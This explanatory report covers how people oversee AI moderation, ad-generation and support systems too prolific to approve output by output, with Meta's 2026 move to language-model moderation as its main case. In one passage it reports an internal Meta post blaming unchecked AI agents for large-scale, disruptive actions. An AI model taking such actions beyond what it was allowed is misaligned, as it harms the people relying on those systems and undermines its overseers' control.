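# How people supervise AI moderation, advertising and customer-support systems that produce too much to approve

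## What does it mean to supervise an AI system without approving each output?

People supervise an AI system by deciding what it may do, checking what it does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. In the simplest arrangement, called prior approval, a person must accept each output before it takes effect. An output is one thing the system produces or does, such as a moderation decision, an ad variation, a chatbot reply or an action on a customer's account. Many systems now produce outputs faster than any staff could read them. Social media platforms use such systems to remove posts, advertisers to write and test ads, and companies to answer customers. The supervisor, the person or team responsible for how the system behaves, never sees most of what it does.

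### Three ordinary cases

When a user uploads a video to TikTok, automated models check its images, audio, title and description before it appears, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general. If the models find nothing, the video goes up. If they find a possible violation, the system removes the video when its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. TikTok automatically removes the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. The user is told the reason and can appeal to a moderator. Without an appeal, a person may never review an automatic removal.

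In advertising, suppose a shoe shop asks a language model for two hundred headlines, and an ad platform shows each one to a few thousand people to find out which draws the most clicks. One headline promises that the shoes prevent injuries. The shop has no evidence for that and nobody there has read the headline, but it may well draw the most clicks. The platform runs its own checks, but they are meant to catch other problems. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but an overstated claim about shoes is very different from a scam.

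Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chatbot whether she can return a coat she bought in a sale three weeks ago. The chatbot says she has thirty days, but the shop's policy allows fourteen for sale items. She discovers the error when the shop refuses the coat. The shop discovers it only if she complains and someone connects her complaint with the chat.

The uploader knows at once that TikTok has removed his video. The customer learns of the mistake late, and nothing tells the people who read the headline that it is bad. A supervisor who waits for complaints will probably hear about far more removed videos than bad headlines.

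### Why prior approval fails

TikTok removed 175,302,085 videos in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to its enforcement report, as summarised in *TikTok removes 175 million videos globally in Q4 2025* by APP, Pakistan's national news agency. That implies about 35 billion uploads in 92 days, or 381 million a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each video can review 960 in eight hours. Reviewing every upload would therefore take about 397,000 reviewers each day, or a staff of about 556,000 if each works five days a week. In its filing, TikTok says it has "thousands" of safety staff.

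The estimate is rough because TikTok rounds the removal rate. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.55%, which would put the daily number of reviewers between about 360,000 and 440,000. An independent count supports the estimate's order of magnitude. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how the platform numbers its posts, used the pattern to collect nearly all posts from one minute of every hour, and estimated that users made 269 million posts on a single day in April 2024. The average video ran for just under 21 seconds, so a reviewer allowed 30 seconds per video would have about nine seconds to decide. Even if decisions took no time, watching every video would still require about 274,000 reviewers. Uploads have since grown. Users published over 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a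 news report on TikTok's later figures. That is about 464 million a day, which would require 483,000 reviewers at 30 seconds per video.

Even if a company hired enough reviewers, it would get little benefit from them. At a removal rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who checked 960 videos a day would see about five that broke a rule. People who approve a machine's work hour after hour also tend to go along with it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. Mammography is a different task from moderation, but someone with half a minute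 per video seems unlikely to resist automation bias better than a specialist.

Volume is only part of the difficulty in advertising and customer support. A person could read two hundred advertising headlines in an hour, but prior approval becomes impractical when a shop wants versions of all two hundred for forty products in ten languages, which makes 80,000. In customer support the obstacle is more often delay. The customer is waiting, and an employee who reads her question, looks up the policy and approves the reply has already done most of the work of answering it.

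Platforms have come to rely even less on human decisions. Automated systems made 87% of TikTok's removals in the last quarter of 2025 and 97.4% in the second quarter of 2026. The remainder, presumably the work of moderators, fell from about 247,000 removals a day to about 54,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called in 2020 for such automation to be highly transparent. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, the group's York and McSherry (2026) now treat it as permanent.

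### Where a person can intervene

Under prior approval, a person checks each output just before it takes effect. Supervisors of high-volume systems work at several other points, starting with the rules. At TikTok, specialists in subjects such as hate speech and experts in local markets write and revise the keywords and detection rules that the models apply. The shoe shop can forbid health claims in its instructions to the model, and the clothing shop can give the chatbot its current returns policy. Because a rule applies to every later output, one person's work on it, including any mistake, can affect many outputs.

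Supervisors can then test the system before release. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only when it consistently outperforms the existing methods. Meta is describing its own procedure, and doesn't say how accurate a model has to be.

Once the system is running, it can pass selected cases to a person, which is called escalation, or a handoff in customer support. TikTok's moderators receive videos that the models flag but cannot settle, and videos with high view counts, where a mistake would reach the most people. If the models flag a video before it appears, it goes up only if a moderator finds no violation, so these videos still need prior approval. But escalation happens only where someone has built it in. EDPS points out that a system with no explicit mechanism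 for deferring to a person can register high uncertainty and still proceed.

After outputs take effect, people can read samples of them and hear complaints, including users' reports of other people's posts and appeals against removals. They can also halt the system, entirely or for one kind of output. Measurements may reveal the need for a halt before any single case does. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. A moderator working through individual appeals could easily have missed the change, but a chart of the daily error rate would have shown it clearly.

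### Deciding cases and watching a stream

These points of intervention call for two kinds of work. A moderator who receives a flagged video reviews it and rules on it. Someone who monitors the stream of outputs looks at counts, rates and a handful of examples, then decides whether to change the system by rewriting a rule, moving a threshold (the score above or below which the system acts alone), or switching something off. Engineers often call the moderator a human "in the loop" and the person monitoring the stream a human "on the loop".

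The European Data Protection Supervisor defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition covers supervision with or without approval of each output. It regards real-time oversight as the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Someone monitoring a stream of outputs usually notices a problem only after that point. By the time a dashboard shows that a chatbot is misquoting the returns policy, some customers have already relied on the wrong answer, and the person monitoring it can only limit how many more will.

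Monitoring a system without approving each output is easier to defend when each error is small and someone can undo it. In a checklist for human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with robust, formal processes for high-risk uses and lighter ones for the rest. A platform can restore a wrongly removed dance video the same day. Losing an account does more damage, and Meta has people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

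A supervisor also needs the authority to act. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In their introduction to a collection of research on human oversight, Wagner and Kuebler (2025) argue that the field should move beyond simplistic models of "human approval" and design more carefully how people and machines divide the work.

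### Counting the errors

Someone who supervises a stream of outputs depends on measurements, and an invented example can define the main ones. A platform receives 1,000 posts, 50 of which break a rule. The system removes 40 posts before anyone sees them.

| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Left up | 14 | 946 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

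The 4 harmless posts that the system removed are false positives. The 14 rule-breaking posts that it left up are false negatives. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rule, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system removed, here 36 out of 50, or 72%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the supervisor lets the system remove posts on weaker evidence, it will catch more of the 14 rule-breaking posts but also remove more of the 946 harmless posts it had left up.

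Prevalence is the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. Suppose the 960 remaining posts collect 100,000 views, 700 of them on the 14 bad posts. Prevalence is then 0.7%. If one of the 14 gains another 10,000 views, prevalence rises to nearly 10%, although precision and recall do not change. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views rather than posts because a post may reach a million people or none. In the second quarter of 2026, 7 or 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of content that broke the rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

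An error rate depends on whether it is measured as a share of removals or of all posts. In the table, 10% of removals are wrong, but wrong removals make up only 0.4% of all posts. Meta has published both kinds of figure. Its enforcement precision on Facebook averaged around 91% in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. It had earlier reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. The two figures are compatible, and the smaller one can still mean many millions of wrongly removed items.

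Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. TikTok's was 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025. This rate leaves out everything that stayed up, so it doesn't measure recall. The system in the table could have a proactive rate of 100% and still miss 14 bad posts out of 50. Meta made the same point in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) about its own rate for hate speech, then above 97%, and called prevalence the more important metric.

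### Sample review and exception review

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real platform, because nobody has read all the posts. Supervisors estimate its entries by sample review, in which people or models grade outputs selected at random with known probabilities. Reviewers grade a sample of removed content to estimate precision, as Meta's *Precision* describes, and a sample of views to estimate prevalence. Supervisors can sample more heavily where violations are common, for instance by drawing more views from Facebook groups than from the main feed, as long as they correct for each view's chance of being selected. The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are.

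Exception review means examining outputs that a rule, a score, a complaint or an alarm has singled out. It is good at finding particular errors to fix. Suppose that 14 of the 960 posts left up break the rule, and that users report 30 posts, including 10 of those 14. A moderator who reads the 30 reported posts finds 10 bad ones, while a random sample of 100 would turn up one or two. But the moderator cannot conclude from the reports that a third of the posts left up are bad, or learn that 4 more bad posts remain.

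Companies sometimes present exceptions as if they were a sample. Responding to criticism of its moderation, TikTok (2026) offered its restoration rate as data on accuracy, saying it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. By the reported totals, it restored 8.4 million videos, or 4.8% of removals. But this percentage is not an estimate of how often the system errs, because a wrongly removed video may stay down if its owner never appeals, and a moderator can wrongly grant or reject an appeal. Reports of bad content have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper on daily sampling at a working platform, found that prevalence correlated only weakly, across policies, with the reports that reviewers had confirmed.

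Sampling can also mislead, because its results depend on the people who grade the samples. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and workflows for its reviewers.

The clothing shop needs to review both complaints and samples of conversations. The complaint about the coat exposes a wrong answer that a random sample of a few hundred chats might never have included, and an employee can correct the policy text that evening. But the shop has to sample conversations about refunds to find out how many other customers received the wrong answer and whether the correction worked.

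## How does automated content moderation work, and what do its human staff still do?

A moderation system runs each post through a series of checks, starting with those that need the least computing power. Each check passes on the cases it can't settle, and people review those that remain at the end. Suppose a woman uploads a photo of a colleague asleep at his desk, with the caption "Employee of the month again". It may be a joke between friends, or it may be her tenth post that month mocking a man who has asked her to stop.

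### From upload to decision

The system first compares the photo with banks of material that people have already judged, such as images of child abuse or terrorist propaganda. It converts the photo into a short code called a hash and looks for the same code, or a very similar one, in the bank. Hashes designed for this purpose barely change when someone resizes or recompresses an image, so the system also finds altered copies. After a reviewer adds one image to the bank, the system can remove thousands of copies that the reviewer never sees. Matching finds only copies, so it can't assess the photo of the sleeping colleague, which is new.

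Classifiers then score the post. A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, so the photo gets separate scores for violations such as nudity, hate speech and bullying. The platform compares these scores with set thresholds to decide what to do. It may remove near-certain violations automatically, as TikTok does. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company's systems rank less certain ones for human review. Suppose the platform removes anything that scores above 0.95 for bullying and leaves up anything below 0.30. The photo scores 0.55, which falls between the two thresholds, so the score alone doesn't decide whether it stays up.

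Captions like this one are hard for classifiers because they contain no insulting word. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and industry practice, notes that older classifiers need thousands of hand-labelled examples and can catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or coded language. A platform can now give a large language model such a post and the text of its policy, and ask it to decide whether the post breaks the policy. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so companies typically use it only for cases that smaller models can't settle.

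The language model may remove the photo, leave it up, or pass it to a person. It might detect the sarcasm in the caption, which the classifier missed. But it cannot determine whether the two colleagues are friends unless the system also supplies the history between them.

### The review queue

Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of a rule that needs human reviewers, because a violation often depends on a personal relationship. Software sends posts that may be bullying to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. A reviewer who can't decide may pass the post to specialists in the company's operations or policy teams.

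Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless. By 2024 Meta was ordering the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it was spreading, and how likely it was to break a rule. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*, Facebook forecasts a post's spread with a model that was trained on the view counts of past posts and also uses trends and the post's privacy settings.

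Meta doesn't say how it weighs the three factors, but multiplying them shows why the order matters. Suppose the photo has a 60% chance of breaking the bullying rule and will get 200 views, while another post has only a 20% chance of inciting violence but will get 500,000. The expected number of views of rule-breaking content is 120 for the photo and 100,000 for the other post, even before the system gives extra weight to violence. The photo goes far down the queue, and if urgent cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can clear them, no reviewer will see it.

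The ordering also affects what the models learn, because Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train them. Reviewers who mostly see severe and fast-spreading posts will label few new examples of quiet bullying between colleagues.

A post like this may not enter the queue unless someone reports it. In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for lesser ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes. A person may still not see a reported post, because Meta's systems settle some reports automatically.

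### What a language model changes

When a moderation policy changes, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier, because it has no written rule that anyone can edit. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it appeared together with signals of a threat. To teach a classifier that distinction, staff would need to collect and label posts about these subjects with and without those signals. With a language model, someone can rewrite the relevant paragraph of the policy and apply it the same day. But an edit that fixes one kind of case can cause errors in another, so the supervisor should first test the new wording on a gold set, a collection of examples that experts have labelled.

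Rewriting the policy may work less well if the company has also trained the model on past decisions, because a model that has learned from thousands of rulings under the old policy may keep following them in borderline cases. Meta trained its model on reviewers' rulings on appeals, among other material, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report by the German outlet heise online.

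Two models can also apply the same written policy differently. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained mainly to follow instructions, labelled too few posts as abusive. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which developers had also tuned on human preferences for safe answers, labelled too many. Both tendencies persisted across several datasets and prompts. These are old models, but the result suggests that a company can change what it removes by replacing the model, without changing its policy.

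A language model can also give a reason for its verdict, such as that the caption mocks a private person, while a classifier returns only a number. The reason helps users who want to appeal and moderators who have to check the decision. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it may not describe what led to the verdict. The model may have flagged the post because phrases like "employee of the month" were common in the bullying posts it was trained on.

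Explanations can also omit evidence. Kath and colleagues review another study, by Meguellati (2025), in which language models explaining toxic posts often cleaned up the toxic expressions, leaving out the words that made the posts harmful. A supervisor can test a stated reason by changing the detail it cites. If the model still removes the photo when the caption is changed to "Monday", the caption probably wasn't the reason for the removal.

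Human moderators may leave even less of a record to check than automated systems do. In 2022 Meta told the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its content decisions, that it couldn't explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post. Its moderators did not have to record their reasons beyond a classification.

### Meta's change of 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first used language models to shorten the queue of posts awaiting human review. In 2025 the models took posts out of the queue when Meta was confident they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. An error at this stage would leave a bad post up but wouldn't remove a harmless one. By May of that year, Meta said the models had begun to outperform people in "select policy areas", as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported.

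On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture, which employ many of its moderators. The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. In late 2024, Meta had still said that people tend to be better at judging nuanced and novel content, but it now said the new systems could adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words and slang.

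The announcement came with results from early tests:

- The systems found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.
- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

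Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The 98% figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

Meta reserved "the most complex, high-impact decisions" for people, including reports to law enforcement and appeals against disabled accounts. The promise doesn't cover the original decision to disable an account, so a model could make that decision and a person would become involved only if the owner appealed. Meta made no similar promise about appeals over individual posts.

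The change soon appeared to be happening faster than "the next few years" had suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. According to heise online, the company planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the plan to four people with knowledge of it and says it covers advertisements as well as posts. ifeng reports that the models took over half of the requests in 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says this happened in 2025.

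Half of review requests is a small share of all moderation decisions, because automated systems were already making most of those decisions. But the requests include many of the cases that the older systems had failed to settle, so the models took over work that Meta had kept for people because it was difficult.

The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality instead. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

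Meta's leaders had considered similar replacements across the company. In August, Katie Paul reported for Reuters in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that under a plan called Project OT, small groups of employees would oversee AI agents doing much of the daily work. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves. The night before Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave.

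By then internal data suggested that the agents were falling short. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises the investigation, reports that code changes to internal systems rose 220% in a year while changes that reached users rose 36%. Major technical and security incidents increased by 40%, and an internal post in April blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

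These figures mostly concern software, so they are weak evidence of how well language models moderate posts. The investigation also does not establish how many moderators lost their jobs. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* notes that Meta declined to say which units the most drastic scenarios covered. The news site heise online expected the first moderation cuts to fall on contractors, whose employees are not on Meta's payroll.

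### Meta's test results and its employees' complaints

Meta defends the change by citing tests in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If a mistake means a wrongful removal, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. The share of correct removals would rise from 90% to about 92%. This improvement is much smaller than the early results for sexual solicitation, which suggests that Meta's March examples came from areas where the systems did unusually well.

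*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints employees made to the Guardian in November 2026 that Meta's automated systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Users have more trouble getting such mistakes corrected than before. One employee called the situation "really a mess" and had tried to contact certain teams about a problem, only to find that they no longer existed.

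The remaining staff work in what employees called "skeleton teams". Accounts of the cuts differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams still have two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), reports that some groups lost half or two-thirds of theirs. An insider quoted by the Financial Times had complained in June that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

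The test result and the complaints could both be accurate, because mistakes can fall on average while rising for one group. Suppose nine-tenths of decisions concern widely spoken languages, where mistakes fall by 20%, and the remaining tenth concern smaller languages, where mistakes rise by 50%. If both groups started with the same error rate, the new total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the old one, or 13% fewer mistakes. An employee who handles cases in the smaller languages would still find the system much less reliable than before. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether this has happened, because the company reports only the average.

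The employees' evidence is also limited, because they hear mostly about cases that went wrong and so can't work out an error rate. Outside monitors have the same problem. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Part of the increase may come from more people reporting cases to the group, and the totals don't show how many takedowns were mistaken or whether a language model made them. Meta said that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation were baseless, and that users can appeal.

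Some mistakes about nuance may come from the policy rather than the model. In the 2022 case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer a user's intent, because decisions were more consistent that way. Under its rules on dangerous individuals and organisations, Meta removed posts whose intent was unclear. A language model that followed such a rule perfectly would still take down some news reports and satire.

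Meta could answer many of these questions by publishing the test. In its March announcement, its page explaining the new systems, and its statements to the press, Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested, how it selected them, or which languages and rules they covered. It also hasn't explained whether a "mistake" includes a missed violation. Finding 10% more violations could mean that the share of violations the system found rose from 50% to 55% or from 80% to 88%, depending on how many there were.

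Meta does not say how it determined the right answer for each post, which is the most important omission. If the answers came from its most experienced reviewers, with whom it compares its models, then the "humans" who made more mistakes were presumably ordinary reviewers. The result would then mean that the models agreed with the experts more often than ordinary reviewers did. That would be useful to know, but the comparison would miss cases where the experts themselves misunderstood a dialect or a joke.

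It is also unclear which model the numbers apply to. Meta gave the same two percentages in June, when it was moving from Gemini to Muse Spark, and in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests".

The Oversight Board had asked for this kind of information within days of the March announcement. Its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, spare reviewers some of the worst material, and improve moderation in languages with little training data. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises could lead to serious harm where human rights are at stake.

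Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also wanted regular performance audits, people to correct the models through retraining, and independent oversight of decisions made by either people or machines. They offered the Board as an assessor. An outside body's test would be more credible than Meta's own summary if that body could draw its own sample of posts and decide for itself how each should have been moderated.

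### The work that remains for people

Meta says its experts will continue to write its policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the hardest decisions. It also plans to strengthen a team of specialists in its rules while reducing its use of vendors.

Policy writers have to be more precise when a model applies the text directly. If a policy allows "friendly joking", an experienced moderator can draw on training sessions and colleagues' advice to decide what the phrase covers, while a model has the text and whatever it learned in training. The writer therefore has to say what counts as a sign of friendship, test the wording on difficult examples, and revise it when the model's decisions differ from the experts'.

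Those examples need labels, and people often disagree about them. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" could be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone, and another in which annotators agreed only moderately about implicitly toxic statements. Language models can reduce the amount of labelling. In one project, researchers used GPT-3 to generate 274,000 toxic and harmless statements for training classifiers. People still had to check the material and correct examples that the model had misclassified.

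Moderators still decide the cases that the system escalates. Meta's *Training review teams* lists some of their tools, including software that highlights slurs by region and notes on how people use certain words. This context matters because the same slur may be an attack when one person uses it and self-empowering when another does. A language model can help by summarising a long comment thread or video transcript and drafting an explanation for the user. The moderator then depends on the summary and may not notice if it omits a comment showing that the people involved are friends.

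Quality auditors check decisions after the system or a moderator has made them. They regrade samples, look for changes in accuracy, and investigate whether a new pattern of errors comes from the policy, the model or the reviewers. According to heise online, critics inside Meta complained that the company had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. AI is also starting to do some of the auditing. In March, Meta said it was using AI to help measure the prevalence of rule-breaking content, and that its next reports would reflect this.

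## Who checks machine-made ad variations?

The advertiser is responsible for an online ad's claims and how it presents the brand, while the platform checks the ad against its own rules. Google has to review every ad before the public can see it, according to Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*. But a platform's reviewer can't tell whether a shoe shop has evidence that its shoes prevent injuries, because only the shop knows that.

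But the shop may never have seen the ad, because platforms' software now assembles, rewrites and illustrates ads from whatever the advertiser submits. Meta still holds the advertiser responsible. According to a spokesperson's comments reported in The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, Meta warns in its terms that the tools sometimes get things wrong and leaves advertisers to check the output.

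### How nineteen lines of text become 32,760 ads

Google's *About responsive search ads* explains that the advertiser enters up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions for a responsive search ad. When someone searches, Google's software chooses up to three headlines and two descriptions, and their order. Over time it tests combinations and favours those that perform best.

Fifteen headlines and four descriptions can make 32,760 different ads if every ad shows three headlines and two descriptions. The headlines can be arranged in 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ways, and the descriptions in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. Reading every possible ad at ten seconds each would take someone 91 hours, but reading the 19 original lines would take a few minutes.

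The true number is higher because some ads show fewer lines, and including those brings the total to 47,280. Google can also move a headline to the start of the description or turn it into a link. According to Meta (2025), its tools similarly create several variations of an image or video ad and show each person the one they seem most likely to respond to.

### Approving the parts

Advertisers approve the parts of an ad and let software combine them. They check each headline, description and image, and list claims that ads may not contain. They can also approve templates, such as "[product] from [price]", which software fills in from the shop's catalogue. One approval covers thousands of products, but a wrong price in the catalogue appears in the ads without review.

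Two headlines can each be true but make a false claim when they appear together. Suppose the shoe shop approves "Waterproof Hiking Boots" and "Boots From £39". Both are true, but the £39 boots are canvas and the cheapest waterproof pair costs £85. A customer who sees the headlines side by side will expect waterproof boots for £39. A person approving the headlines one at a time would have no reason to object to either.

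The shop can prevent this by putting any qualification in the line it applies to, as in "Canvas Boots From £39". It can also check the lines in pairs. Nineteen lines make only 171 pairs, which one person can read in an afternoon, although this would miss a false impression that takes three lines to create. Google tells advertisers to make sure their lines make sense alone and in combination, and comply with the law.

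Google lets advertisers "pin" a line to a fixed position, which helps with text that must always appear, such as a legal disclaimer. The disclaimer has to be pinned to a position that always shows, and Google doesn't guarantee that the third headline or the second description will appear. Pinning it as the first description also cuts the 32,760 combinations to 8,190. Google advises most advertisers against pinning because it leaves the software fewer combinations to test, and warns that it can lower "Ad Strength", Google's rating of the ad. Advertisers who follow the rating will tend to give up control over which lines appear together.

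### What the tools change by default

Approving the parts works only if the advertiser has seen them. Google's "text customization" feature writes extra headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website, and Meta can crop, extend or redraw images. Some of these changes happen unless the advertiser opts out.

| Automatic change | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Google writes text for Performance Max campaigns, which run across its services | On |
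| Google writes text for Search campaigns | The advertiser enables it through AI Max, a set of automated features |
| Meta fits images to different positions on the page | On |
| Meta adds catalogue videos to catalogue ads | On |
| Meta generates backgrounds or extends images | Optional in Meta's instructions for developers, but some brands report automatic enrolment in AI features |

Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* describes the Performance Max default. Meta's default for catalogue videos already applied in Ads Manager, its standard tool for making ads. Vettasseri (2025) announced in *Marketing API* that Meta was extending it, from September 2025, to ads that agencies create with their own software. The software vendor Privyr reports that Meta also turns on "text improvements" by default and preselects other features in many accounts, though a vendor's blog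 is weak evidence of Meta's settings.

Advertisers can restrict the text Google generates by listing up to 25 banned words or phrases and writing up to 40 rules about meaning or tone, according to the trade site PPC News Feed. Google opened this feature, still in beta, to all advertisers in February 2026. In *We’re expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally*, Grover (2026) gives the example rule "don't imply our products are cheap". The shoe shop could ban the word "injury", but the software might then write that the shoes "keep your knees healthy". A rule against health claims covers both wordings if the model interprets it correctly. The restrictions apply only to text that Google generates, so they wouldn't catch a careless headline written by the shop's own staff.

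Advertisers can see the generated lines in one report and the combinations that ran in another, according to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* advises advertisers to monitor the text for accuracy. But customers have already seen a line by the time it appears in the report of ads that ran.

Meta requires a check before an ad runs in at least one case. According to Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, when an agency's software creates an ad with AI-generated features, it must create the ad paused. Someone is then supposed to preview the changes and activate the ad if they are acceptable. This prior approval depends on someone actually looking, because nothing in the procedure Meta describes would stop the software from activating the ad immediately.

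### Ads that surprised the advertiser

The menswear brand True Classic usually aims its Meta ads at men aged 30 to 45. Meta's software replaced the male model in one of the brand's best-performing ads with an AI-generated picture of a cheerful elderly woman. The ad ran for three days before customers alerted the company, according to Briefly's *Meta's AI tools are going rogue*, which relays reporting by Business Insider.

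Customers of Snag, a British tights brand, complained that its ads had begun to feature unusually thin, artificial-looking models. Snag says it never uses generative AI in its creative work. Meta had generated the ads from Snag's existing ones, according to the fashion trade publication Glossy.

In June 2026 an Instagram ad for the outdoor retailer REI showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. REI blamed Meta, saying the company had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI feature, and opted out after the ad went viral, according to OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026).

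Turning off AI features may not be enough to prevent unwanted ads. The agency Formada Social found that features it had disabled came back on and produced new unwanted ads, according to Marketing Brew (2026). Several agencies told Business Insider about the same bug, and someone at one agency said a Meta representative had offered to check her ads by hand before a big launch. The e-commerce agency Common Thread Collective tells brands to compare their live ads with the original files and to recheck the settings within 48 hours of changing them.

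These accounts don't show how often the tools make mistakes. All eight advertisers and agency executives Business Insider spoke to said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine, while Meta says that millions of advertisers find the tools valuable. The cases do suggest that obvious errors, such as a bicycle with two sets of handlebars, are more likely to be noticed than plausible ones. If a generated line gives the wrong material for a shoe, a customer who believes it has no reason to complain until the shoes arrive.

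### Choosing ads by experiment

A platform can find out which of two headlines draws more clicks by showing each to people selected at random. Without random assignment, one headline might reach keener customers and appear better than it is. In ordinary use, Google and Meta choose the version they expect to suit each person, so the click rates in an advertiser's report may reflect differences between audiences as well as between ads.

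A headline can win by luck even when viewers are assigned at random. Suppose the shoe shop's two hundred headlines are all equally good, each with a 3% chance of a click, and the platform shows each to 3,000 people. The average headline gets 90 clicks, and most will get between 71 and 109. The luckiest will probably get about 116, which would make it look nearly 30% better than average even though it is no better than the rest.

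Statistical tests limit such mistakes but don't eliminate them. A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of declaring a new ad better when it is only as good as the old one, so a shop that tests 100 such ads should expect about five false winners. It can retest those five on new viewers, which would leave 0.25 false winners on average. Or it can test every ad at the stricter 0.05% level from the start, which keeps the chance of any false winner to about 5% but requires more views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 3% to 3.3%, the shop would need about 116,000 views of each ad, compared with 42,000 at the 5% level.

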